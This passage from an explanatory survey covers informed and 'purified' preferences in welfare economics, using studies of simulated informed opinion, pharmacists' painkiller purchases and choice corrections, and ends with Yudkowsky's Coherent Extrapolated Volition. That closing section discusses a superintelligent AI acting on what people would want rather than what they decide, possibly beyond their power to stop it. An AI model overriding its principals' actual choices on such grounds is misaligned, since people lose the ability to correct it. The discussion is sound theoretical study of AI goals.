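Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, simulated informed opinion on questions of policy. His method begins with a survey that records people's opinions and backgrounds and tests their knowledge, for instance of who holds high office or which party controls Congress. A statistical model then relates the three. In a simple version,

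log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bK* + *cD* + *dKD*

where *p* is the probability that a person supports a policy, *K* is her quiz score and *D* stands for her background. The last term allows knowledge to affect different groups differently. The researcher then sets *K* to its maximum for everyone, leaves *D* alone, recalculates each person's *p* and takes the average.

Suppose a city asks 100 renters and 100 homeowners about a new tram line. Twenty of the renters and 60 of the homeowners get full marks in the quiz.

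| | Support among lower scorers | Support among top scorers | Actual support | Simulated informed support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 40% | 70% | 46% | 70% |
| Homeowners | 60% | 50% | 54% | 50% |
| Everyone | 47% | 55% | 50% | 60% |

Counting only respondents with full marks would put support for the tram at 55 per cent, because most of them are homeowners. The simulation gives 60 per cent because it keeps the original mix of renters and homeowners. In the simulation, 80 renters become 30 percentage points more likely to support the tram and 40 homeowners become 10 points less likely. Individual probabilities change by an average of 14 points, but total support rises by only 10 because the decreases among homeowners offset part of the increases among renters.

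Althaus's real results follow the same pattern. *The Case for Modelled Democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij 2022) reports that, across all the survey questions in Althaus's 2003 book, the correction changed opinion by an average of 12.8 percentage points for individuals and 6.5 for the public as a whole. Simulated informed opinion was more dovish on foreign policy and less conservative on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on moral issues and the limits of government. On nearly half the questions about governance, the correction changed the public's collective preference.

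Ahlstrom-Vij would like governments to consider deciding elections this way, with everybody voting and a model converting the votes into informed ones. Ahlstrom-Vij illustrated the method with 2,194 people from a 2017 British survey, using six knowledge questions. The model raised support for remaining in the European Union from 49.4 to 54.5 per cent. Remain won 48.1 per cent in the referendum, so a shift of this size could have changed the result.

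The main alternative is to inform people and then ask their opinions. In deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, a representative sample spends a few days with good information before giving its opinions. Althaus objects that well-informed people also have habits of thought and background knowledge that take much longer to acquire. This is fair, but a deliberative poll at least measures the same people's opinions before and after they learn something, which a simulation does not.

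### Which informed voter?

The estimate depends on what the researcher holds constant. A model that ignored people's backgrounds would predict the same informed opinion for everyone, so it couldn't estimate what Ana in particular would think. If it held all her attitudes constant, it could never predict that information would change her mind. Althaus holds constant traits such as income, education, race, religion and party. Ahlstrom-Vij defends this list and would leave out authoritarian tendencies, even though they predict opinions well, because learning about politics early in life may affect whether they develop. But the same concern applies to party, since someone who had learned more might have joined a different one. Holding Ana's party constant preserves her commitments, including any that rest on a mistake, so the researcher has to decide how much information may change about a person.

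It is also hard to tell whether knowledge causes the differences in opinion. Renters who can name several foreign leaders may be more curious than other renters, or have grown up in more political families. Ahlstrom-Vij points out that scores on as few as five quiz questions match interviewers' impressions of how informed people are. He adds that the estimated effects are largest for groups likely to know least, such as people who didn't finish high school. This is good evidence that the quiz measures political knowledge, but it doesn't show that the other 80 renters would agree with the top scorers if they learned the same facts.

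A quiz also leaves out knowledge that people get from experience, such as what it is like to go hungry. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that the model preserves this kind of knowledge by holding income and race constant. But the model must then predict poor people's informed opinions from the opinions of the few poor people who do well in the quiz, and those few may have had easier lives than the rest.

Even a perfect simulation of this kind would not measure welfare. A renter may support the tram because it would help her neighbours, just as Parfit's traveller wanted the stranger to be cured. More knowledge could make her want to help them more without making the tram any better for her. The headache remedies people buy for themselves are a better guide to what they think is good for them.

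### What pharmacists take for a headache

In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 of its own, with the same dose and active ingredient, for $1.99. Bayer may be worth the extra money, or its customers may be making a mistake. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) tried to find out by looking at what experts buy, an approach they compare to Bartels's.

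They used records of the shopping that American households scanned at home from 2004 to 2011. Two surveys, answered by about 49,000 and 56,000 of these households, recorded people's occupations and tested whether they could name the active ingredients in five brands of painkiller. Well-known brands made up 26 per cent of the average household's headache remedy purchases, but only 9 per cent of pharmacists' purchases. Other members of the pharmacists' households may have made some of those purchases. Among pharmacists who lived alone, the figure was 5 per cent, though there were only 22 of them.

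Pharmacists might differ from other people in income or in where they shop. Bronnenberg and colleagues therefore compared people of similar income who bought from the same chain, in the same area and the same quarter of the year. Households in which a pharmacist or doctor did most of the shopping were still 15 percentage points more likely to buy the store's own brand. Lawyers, who also have years of education, bought more of the famous brands than pharmacists, doctors or nurses did. Among shoppers who could name every ingredient and believed that store brands were just as safe, working in health care made little difference. This suggests that pharmacists choose differently mostly because of what they know about painkillers, not because they have an unusual preference for plain packaging.

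Informed shoppers don't always choose the cheaper product. Chefs bought store brands for 77 per cent of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60 per cent for the average household. But across 241 categories of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a famous brand by an average of only 2 per cent. If the researchers had assumed that all famous brands were a waste of money, they would have counted chefs' purchases of them as mistakes too.

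To turn such comparisons into a measure of welfare, they ask what the brand is really worth to the shopper. If she would stop buying it once she was informed, then

gain from informed choice = extra price of the brand − its true extra value to her

Bayer costs $4.30 more than the CVS tablets. Suppose a shopper buys it because she thinks it is worth $5 more. If it is worth only $1 more to her, perhaps because she finds the familiar box comforting, she would gain $3.30 by switching. If it is worth $4.50 more, she overestimates it slightly but is still right to buy it. Her purchases reflect only what she thinks the brand is worth, so Bronnenberg and colleagues infer its true value from the choices of experts. They estimate that if everyone chose as pharmacists and doctors do, at current prices, shoppers would gain the equivalent of 4 per cent of total spending on headache remedies. Annual spending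 is $2.88 billion, so the gain would be about $115 million a year.

This calculation assumes that the brand has the same true value for informed and uninformed people. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this could fail if people's faith in a brand makes it work better. Suppose the shopper's faith in Bayer gives her extra relief worth $6. She is then $1.70 better off buying it, and a friend who explained that the tablets were identical would leave her worse off. An informed version of her would buy the CVS tablets for herself, but as an ideal advisor she might want the actual shopper to keep buying Bayer and never hear about the ingredients.

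### Sugary drinks and self-control

People can know all the facts about a product and still buy too much of it. In their study of sugary drinks, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) therefore used a benchmark consumer who is both informed and self-controlled.

In a hypothetical example, a man drinks ten cans of cola a week. Otherwise similar people who know as much about nutrition as a dietitian drink nine, and those who also have good self-control drink seven. An analyst would attribute one of his cans to ignorance and two to weak self-control, and could then set a tax to discourage all three.

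The can he drinks out of ignorance is like Lonnie's milk, since he wants it only because he is missing a fact. The other two are more like Ana's film. To count them as errors, the analyst has to side with the planner against the doer, and no comparison between consumers can show that this is right. Self-control is also hard to separate from taste. People who find it easy to refuse cola may not like it much, and then their seven cans are a poor guide to how many he should drink.

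### Where stand-ins fail

Experts can't correct errors that they share with everyone else. If no physiotherapist has heard of the brace that would help Ana, researchers who study how physiotherapists treat their own knees will conclude that an informed Ana would choose the exercises. The method estimates what a person would choose with the best knowledge that some people already have, which is closer to Brandt's "available" information than to Lonnie-Plus's full knowledge. It also corrects only the kind of ignorance that the researcher measured, so a woman who buys aspirin like a pharmacist may still be wrong about why she gets headaches.

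The method works best when learning about something doesn't change what people care about. A pharmacist can know what is in a box of Bayer and still want from a painkiller what everyone else wants. Parents would be a poor benchmark for childless people, because having children changes what people care about as well as what they know. Experienced people are the least reliable benchmark for choices like Ana's between touring and teaching, where an adviser might be most useful.

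### Letting people correct themselves

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, avoid stand-ins by showing people their own inconsistencies. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, pointed out where those choices conflicted with basic principles of rational choice, and let the students reconsider. On average, the revised choices followed almost all of the principles more closely.

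Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, also asked whether people wanted to follow such principles. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, considered six rules for choosing between lotteries. One was transitivity, which picks A over C for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that real money could depend on the decision. To test whether participants would accept any rule they were offered, the researchers also included the opposite of each one, such as a rule that picks C over A for the same person. About 85 per cent of participants accepted each original rule, and about 10 per cent accepted each opposite.

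They then chose between lotteries the researchers had selected to tempt them into breaking the rules. In one example, someone picks a 20 per cent chance of $10 when the alternatives are a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7. When the $7 lottery is removed, she switches to the 40 per cent chance of $6. This breaks a rule called independence of irrelevant alternatives, because removing a lottery she hadn't chosen changed her choice. People who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't.

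Finally, participants saw each conflict on screen and could change their lottery choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing. Across 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict unresolved in 37 per cent. When they had broken one of the opposite rules, they gave up the rule more often (35 per cent) than they changed their choices to fit it (20 per cent). Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that revised choices better reflect what people want, since people make them with more information. They conclude that violations of the sensible rules are often mistakes.

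Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. They found that people were clearly more willing to correct their choices to follow a sensible rule than to follow its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. They then retested independence of irrelevant alternatives online with 451 new participants and found a much smaller effect. People who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected an average of 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. In the original laboratory data, the figures were 71 and 17 per cent. The online participants were also less discerning, since 51 per cent of them accepted the opposite rule.

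The most disputed rule is independence. If someone prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Paris, independence requires her to prefer a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of Rome to an otherwise identical ticket with the same chance of Paris. People often break the rule when the prizes are sums of money and one option is certain. According to Bayle and colleagues, experiments by Humphrey and Kruse in 2024 and 2025 found that people go on breaking it even after hearing the arguments for it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that both kinds of experiment involve some "education" or "preaching", so a change of mind may partly reflect how persuasive the lesson was.

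Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may reject the independence rule, or may find it too complicated to notice when they have broken it. An economist who corrects people's choices to fit a rule they reject is overruling them. But when people break the rule without noticing, the corrected choices might be what they would want if they reasoned more clearly.

Leaving a choice unrevised doesn't settle which explanation is right. Ninety per cent of participants accepted the most popular of the six rules, which was to choose a lottery that gives a better chance of winning more than any given amount. It is hard to imagine why anyone would want to break this rule, yet participants left about half of their violations unrevised. Some may not have understood the explanation they were given, and others may have been tired.

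Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online study of independence with 500 people, which included a test of whether they question the first answer that comes to mind. People with below-average scores changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 36 per cent of conflicts and gave up the rule in 17 per cent. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27 per cent and gave up the rule in 30 per cent. If better reasoning brought people closer to a single set of true preferences that obeyed independence, the better reasoners should have been more inclined to keep the rule. They may have had good reasons to reject it, or, as some critics of this approach maintain, they may have had no settled preference to discover.

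## Is there a true preference beneath the errors?

The belief that people have settled preferences beneath their mistakes has influenced governments mainly through nudges, which change how people see their options without restricting their choice. Sunstein and Thaler introduce nudges with the example of a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is at the front of the counter. The manager could arrange the food at random, to make the most money, or to make her customers better off. Something has to go at the front, so she can't avoid influencing her customers, and Sunstein and Thaler think she should do it for the customers' benefit.

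They add that customers should be better off "as judged by themselves". This condition separates nudging from a mother rationing her two-year-old's chocolate. She acts for the child's good, but he wants the chocolate and isn't making a mistake by any standard he can understand. The manager, by contrast, is helping adults get what they want.

But her customers want whichever is at the front, cake or fruit. Sunstein and Thaler therefore appeal to the preferences people would have if they had full information and complete self-control. Economists and philosophers use the term "preference purification" for the attempt to infer such preferences from flawed choices.

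Sunstein has since proposed a more cautious rule. Outsiders should presume that each person is the best judge of what will promote her welfare, provided she is adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioural biases. To apply the rule, officials would look at what people choose when they have the facts, when they choose actively instead of accepting a default, when they are free of present bias and undue optimism, and when they attend to everything that matters. In one of his examples, a car buyer turns down a $75 safety package that includes a rear-view camera. If most buyers who understood the risks would pay for the camera, her refusal is weak evidence that she is better off without it.

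Sunstein would also let officials set aside an informed and unbiased choice if it led to a life that is bad on any reasonable account, though he wants them to hesitate first. They would then be relying on something like a short objective list, since the intervention would no longer make the person better off as judged by herself.

### A rational agent in a faulty shell

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, defend their critique of preference purification against Hausman. The critique runs roughly as follows:

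1. People's choices often depend on things that seem irrelevant to their welfare.
2. Purification treats such choices as errors and looks for the preference that would remain without them.
3. This preference can guide a planner only if it does not depend on the same irrelevant things.
4. It is also meant to be the person's own judgement, so no fact outside her mind guarantees that it will be consistent.
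5. Purification therefore assumes that she has access to some way of reasoning that would produce consistent preferences.
6. Psychology gives no reason to believe in such a way of reasoning, and even perfect reasoning might not produce consistent preferences.
7. So removing her errors may leave no single preference to satisfy.

In an experiment that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler reported in 1990, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had been given the mug were willing to sell it for a median of $7.12. It is hard to see why owning a mug for a few minutes should double its value, but this doesn't show which figure is wrong. Purification is easier when people overpay for electricity because they find the tariffs confusing. The electricity is identical under every tariff, so everyone can agree that the cheapest is best.

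Infante and colleagues say that purification implicitly models a person as a rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. The agent knows what it wants, but the shell gives it poor information, introduces errors into its calculations and fails to carry out its decisions. Psychologists contrast fast, automatic thinking with slow, deliberate thinking, which a defender might identify with the agent. Deliberate thinking evolved later and seems mainly to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

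"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" uses a thought experiment to test whether better reasoning would reveal a true preference. Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, and he has the willpower to take the fruit if his reasons favour it. But suppose his reasons don't settle how much pleasure a given gain in health is worth. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of good reasoning by acting on that feeling. He may therefore take cake on some days and fruit on others without making any errors.

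One could insist that a fully rational person must have a ranking. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, notes that others may be able to exploit someone whose choices are inconsistent, which might give that person a practical reason to pick one ranking and stick to it. But if SuperReasoner picked by tossing a coin, the manager could not infer the result from Joe's choices. Even if she could, Thoma argues, Joe's own wishes would be no more definite than before.

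The cafeteria case does not show that purification always fails, because it assumes that Joe's reasons don't settle the choice. That assumption is plausible when he is choosing between cake and fruit, but not between gin and petrol.

### Which choice was the error?

Even an economist with a theory of rational choice may not know which choice to correct. The economist Maurice Allais devised a puzzle in which people make two choices:

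- **Choice A:** $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing
- **Choice B:** an 11 per cent chance of $500,000, or a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million

Many people take the certain money in A and the chance of $2.5 million in B. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability and adding up the results. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, taking the certain money in A implies

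*u*($500,000) > 0.1*u*($2.5m) + 0.89*u*($500,000)

which simplifies to 0.11*u*($500,000) > 0.1*u*($2.5m). Taking the chance of $2.5 million in B implies the reverse. The theory therefore rules out this pair of choices, but it doesn't say which of them to change.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who accepted the theory, found that he had made both choices himself. He redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever option he takes, so only the other 11 matter. For those 11, he found he preferred $500,000 for certain to a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million, and he concluded that his answer to B had been the error. This was a reasonable way to decide which of his inclinations to trust, but someone else might have trusted a different one.

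A doctor faces a similar problem when she must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about medical risks conflict. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker propose estimating how much weight the patient gave to each probability and replacing these weights with the actual probabilities. Infante and colleagues object that the patient may have had no false beliefs to correct. The probabilities were stated in the survey, and the patient could probably have repeated them. They accept that the doctor may need to make the answers consistent before using them, but argue that she should not claim to have discovered what the patient wanted all along.

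### Joe at the counter and Joe at the mirror

*On the Econ within* (Hausman 2016) questions the claims that purified preferences have no basis in psychology and that there is little evidence about them. In Hausman's version, Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, which suggests that he truly prefers fruit. Infante and colleagues answer that Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. In front of the mirror he thinks about his waistline and regrets the cake, but at the counter he may think it a good moment to be spontaneous. An economist who takes Joe's view at the mirror as his true preference has to show that he reasons badly at the counter.

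DesRoches describes a more definite version of Joe in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*. This Joe is committed to his health. He cares about it steadily, plans his meals around it, and on reflection thinks he has good reasons to do so. Fruit fits his plan wherever it is on the counter, and DesRoches treats this as evidence that fruit is better for him. The commitment belongs to the actual Joe, so the argument needs no inner agent. But it doesn't help with people who have made no such commitment, and most people don't have firm principles about dessert.

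Hausman could also concede that Joe has no hidden ranking. On his evidential view, preferences are only evidence of welfare, and analysts should avoid relying on those that result from inertia, inattention, addiction and similar flaws. Fumagalli objects that this view applies to a limited range of cases, since Hausman admits that people often don't meet the conditions that make their preferences good evidence.

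### Fumagalli's defence

Fumagalli defends informed preferences against five objections, including the charge that they presuppose an inner rational agent. He replies that the conditions of information and consistency apply to preferences regardless of how a person came to have them. Similarly, an accountant can check whether a company's books balance without assuming that the company has a perfect bookkeeper. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, also thinks the debate would benefit from separating procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Fumagalli's reply is a good answer to the charge about inner agents, but it does not deal with SuperReasoner, whose preference between cake and fruit is well informed and still depends on the display.

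Other critics doubt that anyone can reconstruct informed preferences, because the same choices often fit several reconstructions. Fumagalli thinks that people's choices are rarely that inconsistent, and that analysts can often work with a range of values. Suppose a student values a mug at $3.12 or $7.12, depending on how someone asks her. At either value, buying it for $2 would be good for her and buying it for $10 would be bad, but the range doesn't determine whether buying it for $5 would be good or bad.

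A more basic objection is that a person's wanting something doesn't make it good for her, however well informed she is. Fumagalli replies that informed preferences are often about a person's own life, and that switching to another theory would not get rid of disputed cases. Both points are true, but they give little positive reason to think that satisfying a preference is what makes a person better off.

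He also accepts that economists may mean different things by "preference", such as a pattern of choices or a mental attitude, depending on their purpose. But a pattern of choices cannot be enough for a theory of what welfare consists in, because a machine that chooses consistently would have one too.

Finally, some critics want to replace preferences with the desires behind them. Fumagalli answers that desires are often vague and that theorists disagree about which ones count. He quotes the economist Mario Rizzo, who favours looking at desires and calls the connection between counterfactual preferences and an actual person's welfare "tenuous". Fumagalli takes this doubt to affect only fully informed preferences. Yet if Joe knows nothing about nutrition, the preference he would form after an hour with a dietitian is counterfactual too. Joe can't become fully informed, but he can spend that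 hour with a dietitian and find out whether an economist guessed his preference correctly.

### Leaving some questions open

Thoma agrees with much of the critique. If consistent hidden preferences were real mental states, everyone who chose inconsistently would be acting against their own better judgement, yet people who choose inconsistently in Allais's problem don't seem weak-willed. If hidden preferences are only what a person would want in other circumstances, they may not reflect what she wants now. Lonnie needs the pharmacist, for example, but Lonnie-Plus has no use for him.

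She nonetheless argues that Bernheim and Rangel's method, which ranks one option above another only if a person never chooses the second when both are available, survives the critique. On her interpretation, a person's interests depend on more basic desires about features of the options, such as taste, health and cost. Joe combines these desires only when he has to choose. If he always takes fruit over a plate of cold sprouts, wherever the sprouts are placed, his desires are clear enough to rank the two. If he switches between cake and fruit, his desires may not be clear enough to rank them, and the economist should leave open which is better for him.

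This interpretation is persuasive because it starts from the critics' own explanation of Joe's behaviour. It is less persuasive when applied to the choices he makes consistently, since a person can make the same mistake every time.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim proposes a way to exclude some mistakes. He counts a choice as a mistake only if it rests on a description of the options that conflicts with information available to the person, and she would have chosen another option on offer without that misdescription. Suppose Norma wants an apple and has read that it is in the yellow box, but she muddles the colours and opens the red one, which contains a pear. Her choice is a mistake, but Joe's choice of cake is not, because he can see what it is. Ana's choice of the film isn't a mistake either. Even her ignorance of the brace doesn't count, unless "available" information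 includes whatever she could have looked up.

Bernheim wants economists to respect people's judgements about ends and correct only those about means. Sunstein replies that nearly everything can be described as a means. Norma, for example, wants the apple because she expects to enjoy it, and she could be wrong about that. If the only real end is a good life, officials could overrule almost any choice while claiming to respect people's ends.

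### Valuing the chance to choose

Sugden (2005) stops looking for a true preference. In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, he describes going into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and noticing some chilled drinks. He is thirsty and buys a sweet drink, which he normally dislikes, only because of the shelf it is on. He may realise that he could easily have chosen differently, but he values being able to have the drink when he wants it. This judgement is stable even though his desire for the drink is not, so he proposes that economists value people's opportunities to act on their preferences, whatever those turn out to be.

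He tests the idea on a man who can buy a lottery ticket for £11 and later sell it back for £9. The ticket has a 1-in-100 chance of winning £1,000. The man takes more risks when he is unhappy, and then the ticket is worth more than £11 to him. When he is happy, it is worth less than £9. Suppose he starts out unhappy and buys the ticket. There is an even chance that he will have cheered up by the next stage, in which case he sells it and loses £2. If we treat his moods as two selves, Sugden's figures give these expected utilities:

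| What the man is free to do | Unhappy self | Happy self | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and later sell | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Buy but not sell | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each self would like to restrict the other, and a weighted average like Pettigrew's would favour a restriction over complete freedom, whatever the weights. Sugden instead treats the man as one continuing person, made up of whichever selves act at different times. This person wanted to buy the ticket and did, then wanted to sell it and did. He can accept both choices as his own while admitting that together they cost him £2.

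The formal rule compares menus of options. Menu A is at least as good as menu B if, for every item in B, A contains something the person would rank at least as high in every mood he might be in. Adding an option therefore never makes a menu worse, however badly the person is likely to use it. Once the man has a ticket, he can keep it or sell it. Removing the right to sell makes his menu worse, because he might be in a mood to sell.

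### Addiction and Ana's invitation

Addiction is an obvious difficulty for Sugden's rule. Lecouteux (2021), in *Reconciling normative and behavioural economics*, cites a study of long-term heroin users who were taking a substitute drug. Just before their usual dose, they were willing to pay much more for an extra dose than they were just after it, even when the extra dose would not arrive for five days. The study had only 13 participants, but its result resembles the finding that hungry office workers order less healthy snacks for next week. Under Sugden's rule alone, these users benefit from being able to buy the drug both before and after their usual dose.

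Sugden makes an exception for preferences that people disavow. Someone who enjoys drinking might support a law that stops people from making serious long-term decisions while drunk. In such cases, Sugden suggests treating the passing preference as if it belonged to an alien self, with whom the continuing person is playing a game. That seems right for a heroin user who hates his craving. But a user in withdrawal may disavow his resolution to quit, and then someone has to decide which disavowal counts. Choosing the calmer one because it is calmer would reintroduce the planner.

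Ana is a more awkward case, because she isn't addicted and may not disavow either of her choices. Suppose that the invitation she wants to send her friend on Monday would make backing out impossible. Sending it would shrink her menu for Tuesday from {exercise, film} to {exercise}. The larger menu contains everything in the smaller one, so by Sugden's rule she cannot gain by binding herself. Sugden accepts this and says that an opportunity to constrain oneself has zero value.

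Yet on Monday Ana would give up as much as 1 unit of enjoyment to be sure of exercising. So a theory that values people's ability to do what they want, when they want it, gives no value to a guarantee she wants on Monday. Sugden could reply that if she is serious, she is disavowing her Tuesday preference as that of an alien self. But then the same may be true of everyone who joins a Christmas club, and he wanted such cases to be exceptional.

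If Ana is committed to the health of her knee, DesRoches would recommend that she stick to her plan without the friend. Suppose that having the friend there would reduce her enjoyment on Tuesday by 1 unit. With her *β* of 0.5, Monday's Ana values exercising with the friend at 0.5 × (−7 + 8) = +0.5 and exercising alone at +1. Tuesday's Ana values them at −3 and −2. Both would rather she exercised alone than with the friend. But Tuesday's Ana can also watch the film, which she values at 0, and her preference for exercising alone over exercising with the friend gives her no reason to turn the film down.

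### What an official may do

Lecouteux considers what different views of the self imply for Octave, who is overweight because of what he likes to eat. The positions above would allow an official to respond in different ways:

| Position | What an official may do about Octave |
|---|---|
| Sunstein and Thaler's original proposal | Steer him towards what he would choose with full information and self-control, but leave every option open |
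| Sunstein's later presumption | Inform or nudge him, and perhaps tax or restrict some foods if there is good evidence of error or serious harm to him |
| Fumagalli | Use his informed preferences to assess how a policy affects his welfare, leaving open whether to intervene |
| Bernheim, as Thoma interprets him | Correct for clear misunderstandings about the food, but otherwise defer to his choices |
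| Hausman | Discount distorted choices when measuring welfare, but try to persuade him with reasons |
| Sugden | Protect his range of options, and restrict them only where he disavows his own preference |

Hausman, Sunstein and Thaler all accept purification, but Hausman differs from the other two on nudges. In a paper with Brynn Welch, he argued that a nudge that exploits flaws in people's thinking reduces their control over their own decisions, even when it benefits them. He can therefore agree that Octave would be better off eating fruit and still object to hiding the cake.

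Thoma questions whether officials should correct people's choice of means. Some liberals think officials should defer even to people who are wrong about what is ultimately good for them. These liberals need to explain why officials should not also defer to people who are wrong about how to achieve it. If officials should defer because people have a right to run their own lives, that right seems to cover both kinds of mistake.

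Lecouteux also describes Octavia, who never departs from a healthy diet. She is consistent and self-controlled, so an official looking for errors would not intervene. But suppose she diets because her society despises fat women, and she would not accept this influence if she became aware of it. Lecouteux thinks this could justify some kind of public policy, though not one that steered her towards food she doesn't want.

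## Extrapolated volition as a goal for AI

The officials in these debates could do little more than tax Octave's food or move it to another shelf, and their successors could reverse the decision. A superintelligent AI, far more capable than any person or government, could do much more to people for their own good, and they might be unable to stop it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what goal such an AI should have. He feared that a careless choice would be fatal. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might cover the solar system in tiny smiley faces. He didn't trust programmers to list moral principles either, because any short list would leave out most of what people care about.

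He proposed that the AI instead work out what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better, and act on those wishes where they agree. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. He was still revising the idea when he published it, and wrote that he might scrap it in 2005.

### Fred's two boxes

In Yudkowsky's basic example, Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes, only one of which contains it. Fred guesses box A and asks a friend for it, but the friend knows that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*.

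He gives four explanations of why handing over box A would not help Fred: Fred would be happier with box B; if he got box A, he would later wish he had chosen box B; he wanted box A only because he thought the diamond was in it; and if he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B. These explanations appeal, in turn, to Fred's experiences, a later self's preference, what he wants for its own sake, and his informed preference. The example seems easy because all four favour box B. They do not all favour the same choice for Ana's Tuesday evening, because she may later wish she had exercised even though she knew exactly what the exercises and the film would be like.

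Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and his answer might depend on how he was educated. But the present Fred already has some relevant wishes. He may not know what a paperclip is, yet he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

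### The clauses of the definition

Yudkowsky defines CEV by imagining a series of changes to the people whose wishes the AI is working out. The simplest is that they "knew more", as Fred would if he knew about box B. Every idealised standard has a condition like this. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* specifies that people would know everything the AI knew, which is more than Brandt's "available" information but possibly less than Railton gives Lonnie-Plus.

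The people would also have "thought faster", which Yudkowsky extends to thinking more cleverly. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might prefer a simpler method after another week's thought. Rawls, Harsanyi and Arneson also require careful deliberation. Rawls lets people stop deliberating when more thought isn't worth the effort, but an AI that could predict the result of a thousand years' thought would have much less reason to stop early.

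The next clause, "were more the people we wished we were", deals with desires that people would rather not have. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Harsanyi would disregard everyone's malice, whereas Yudkowsky's clause relies on Fred's own ideals, so it would not exclude the malice of a man who hated Steve and was proud of it. The clause also assumes that Fred's ideals should prevail over his hatred. Carlsmith questioned that assumption in the case of Harriet, who wished she did not want her colleague to suffer.

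Finally, the people would have "grown up farther together", so the AI should predict how they would influence one another, not how each would develop alone. Theories of individual welfare have no close equivalent to this condition. Brandt tried to exclude other people's influence from his procedure, whereas Yudkowsky hoped that contact with others would make people kinder. Fishkin's deliberative polls come closer, though they last only a few days.

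Yudkowsky adds that the AI should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want it to. If Fred would not want his jealousy to affect the result, the AI should disregard that jealousy. This resembles Rosati's requirement that a person's idealised preferences count only if the actual person would accept the conditions that produced them.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed rough measures of three of the ways an extrapolation can go wrong. One is *spread*, or unpredictability. For example, an AI might be able to predict only a 30 per cent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Carlsmith's altruist has a large spread because her values depend on which book she reads first.

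*Muddle* is inconsistency in what a person wants. A person is muddled if he would not want a banana once he had one but would complain if he didn't get one. Bykvist's man is muddled about marriage because he will regret his choice whether or not he marries.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. Ana would readily agree to the brace once she heard about it, so the distance is short. At medium distance, a person would need a lot of education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At long distance, she would find it incomprehensible, as ordinary Joe does when galaxy Joe recommends a world of tiny mirror-like machines.

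Yudkowsky's initial rule was that all three should make the AI more hesitant, and that requests to act should lose weight faster than warnings not to act. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. The AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. The rule is a sensible way to listen to a wiser self without obeying it. But heeding a warning can also leave someone worse off. If galaxy Joe's warning against the happy puppies counts for more than his request for the mirrors, ordinary Joe may end up with neither.

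Before publishing, Yudkowsky decided that this rule did not belong in the AI's starting instructions. A rule that requires wide agreement for every large change is itself hard to change. He preferred to let the extrapolated people decide whether they wanted it.

He did not want people to treat their friends this way. He thought that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's decision should stand, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering. But he saw little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that warns him his wish is deadly and then grants it. Many liberals would object that the warning makes the two cases morally very different, because it leaves the choice to Fred.

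### A procedure, not a definition of welfare

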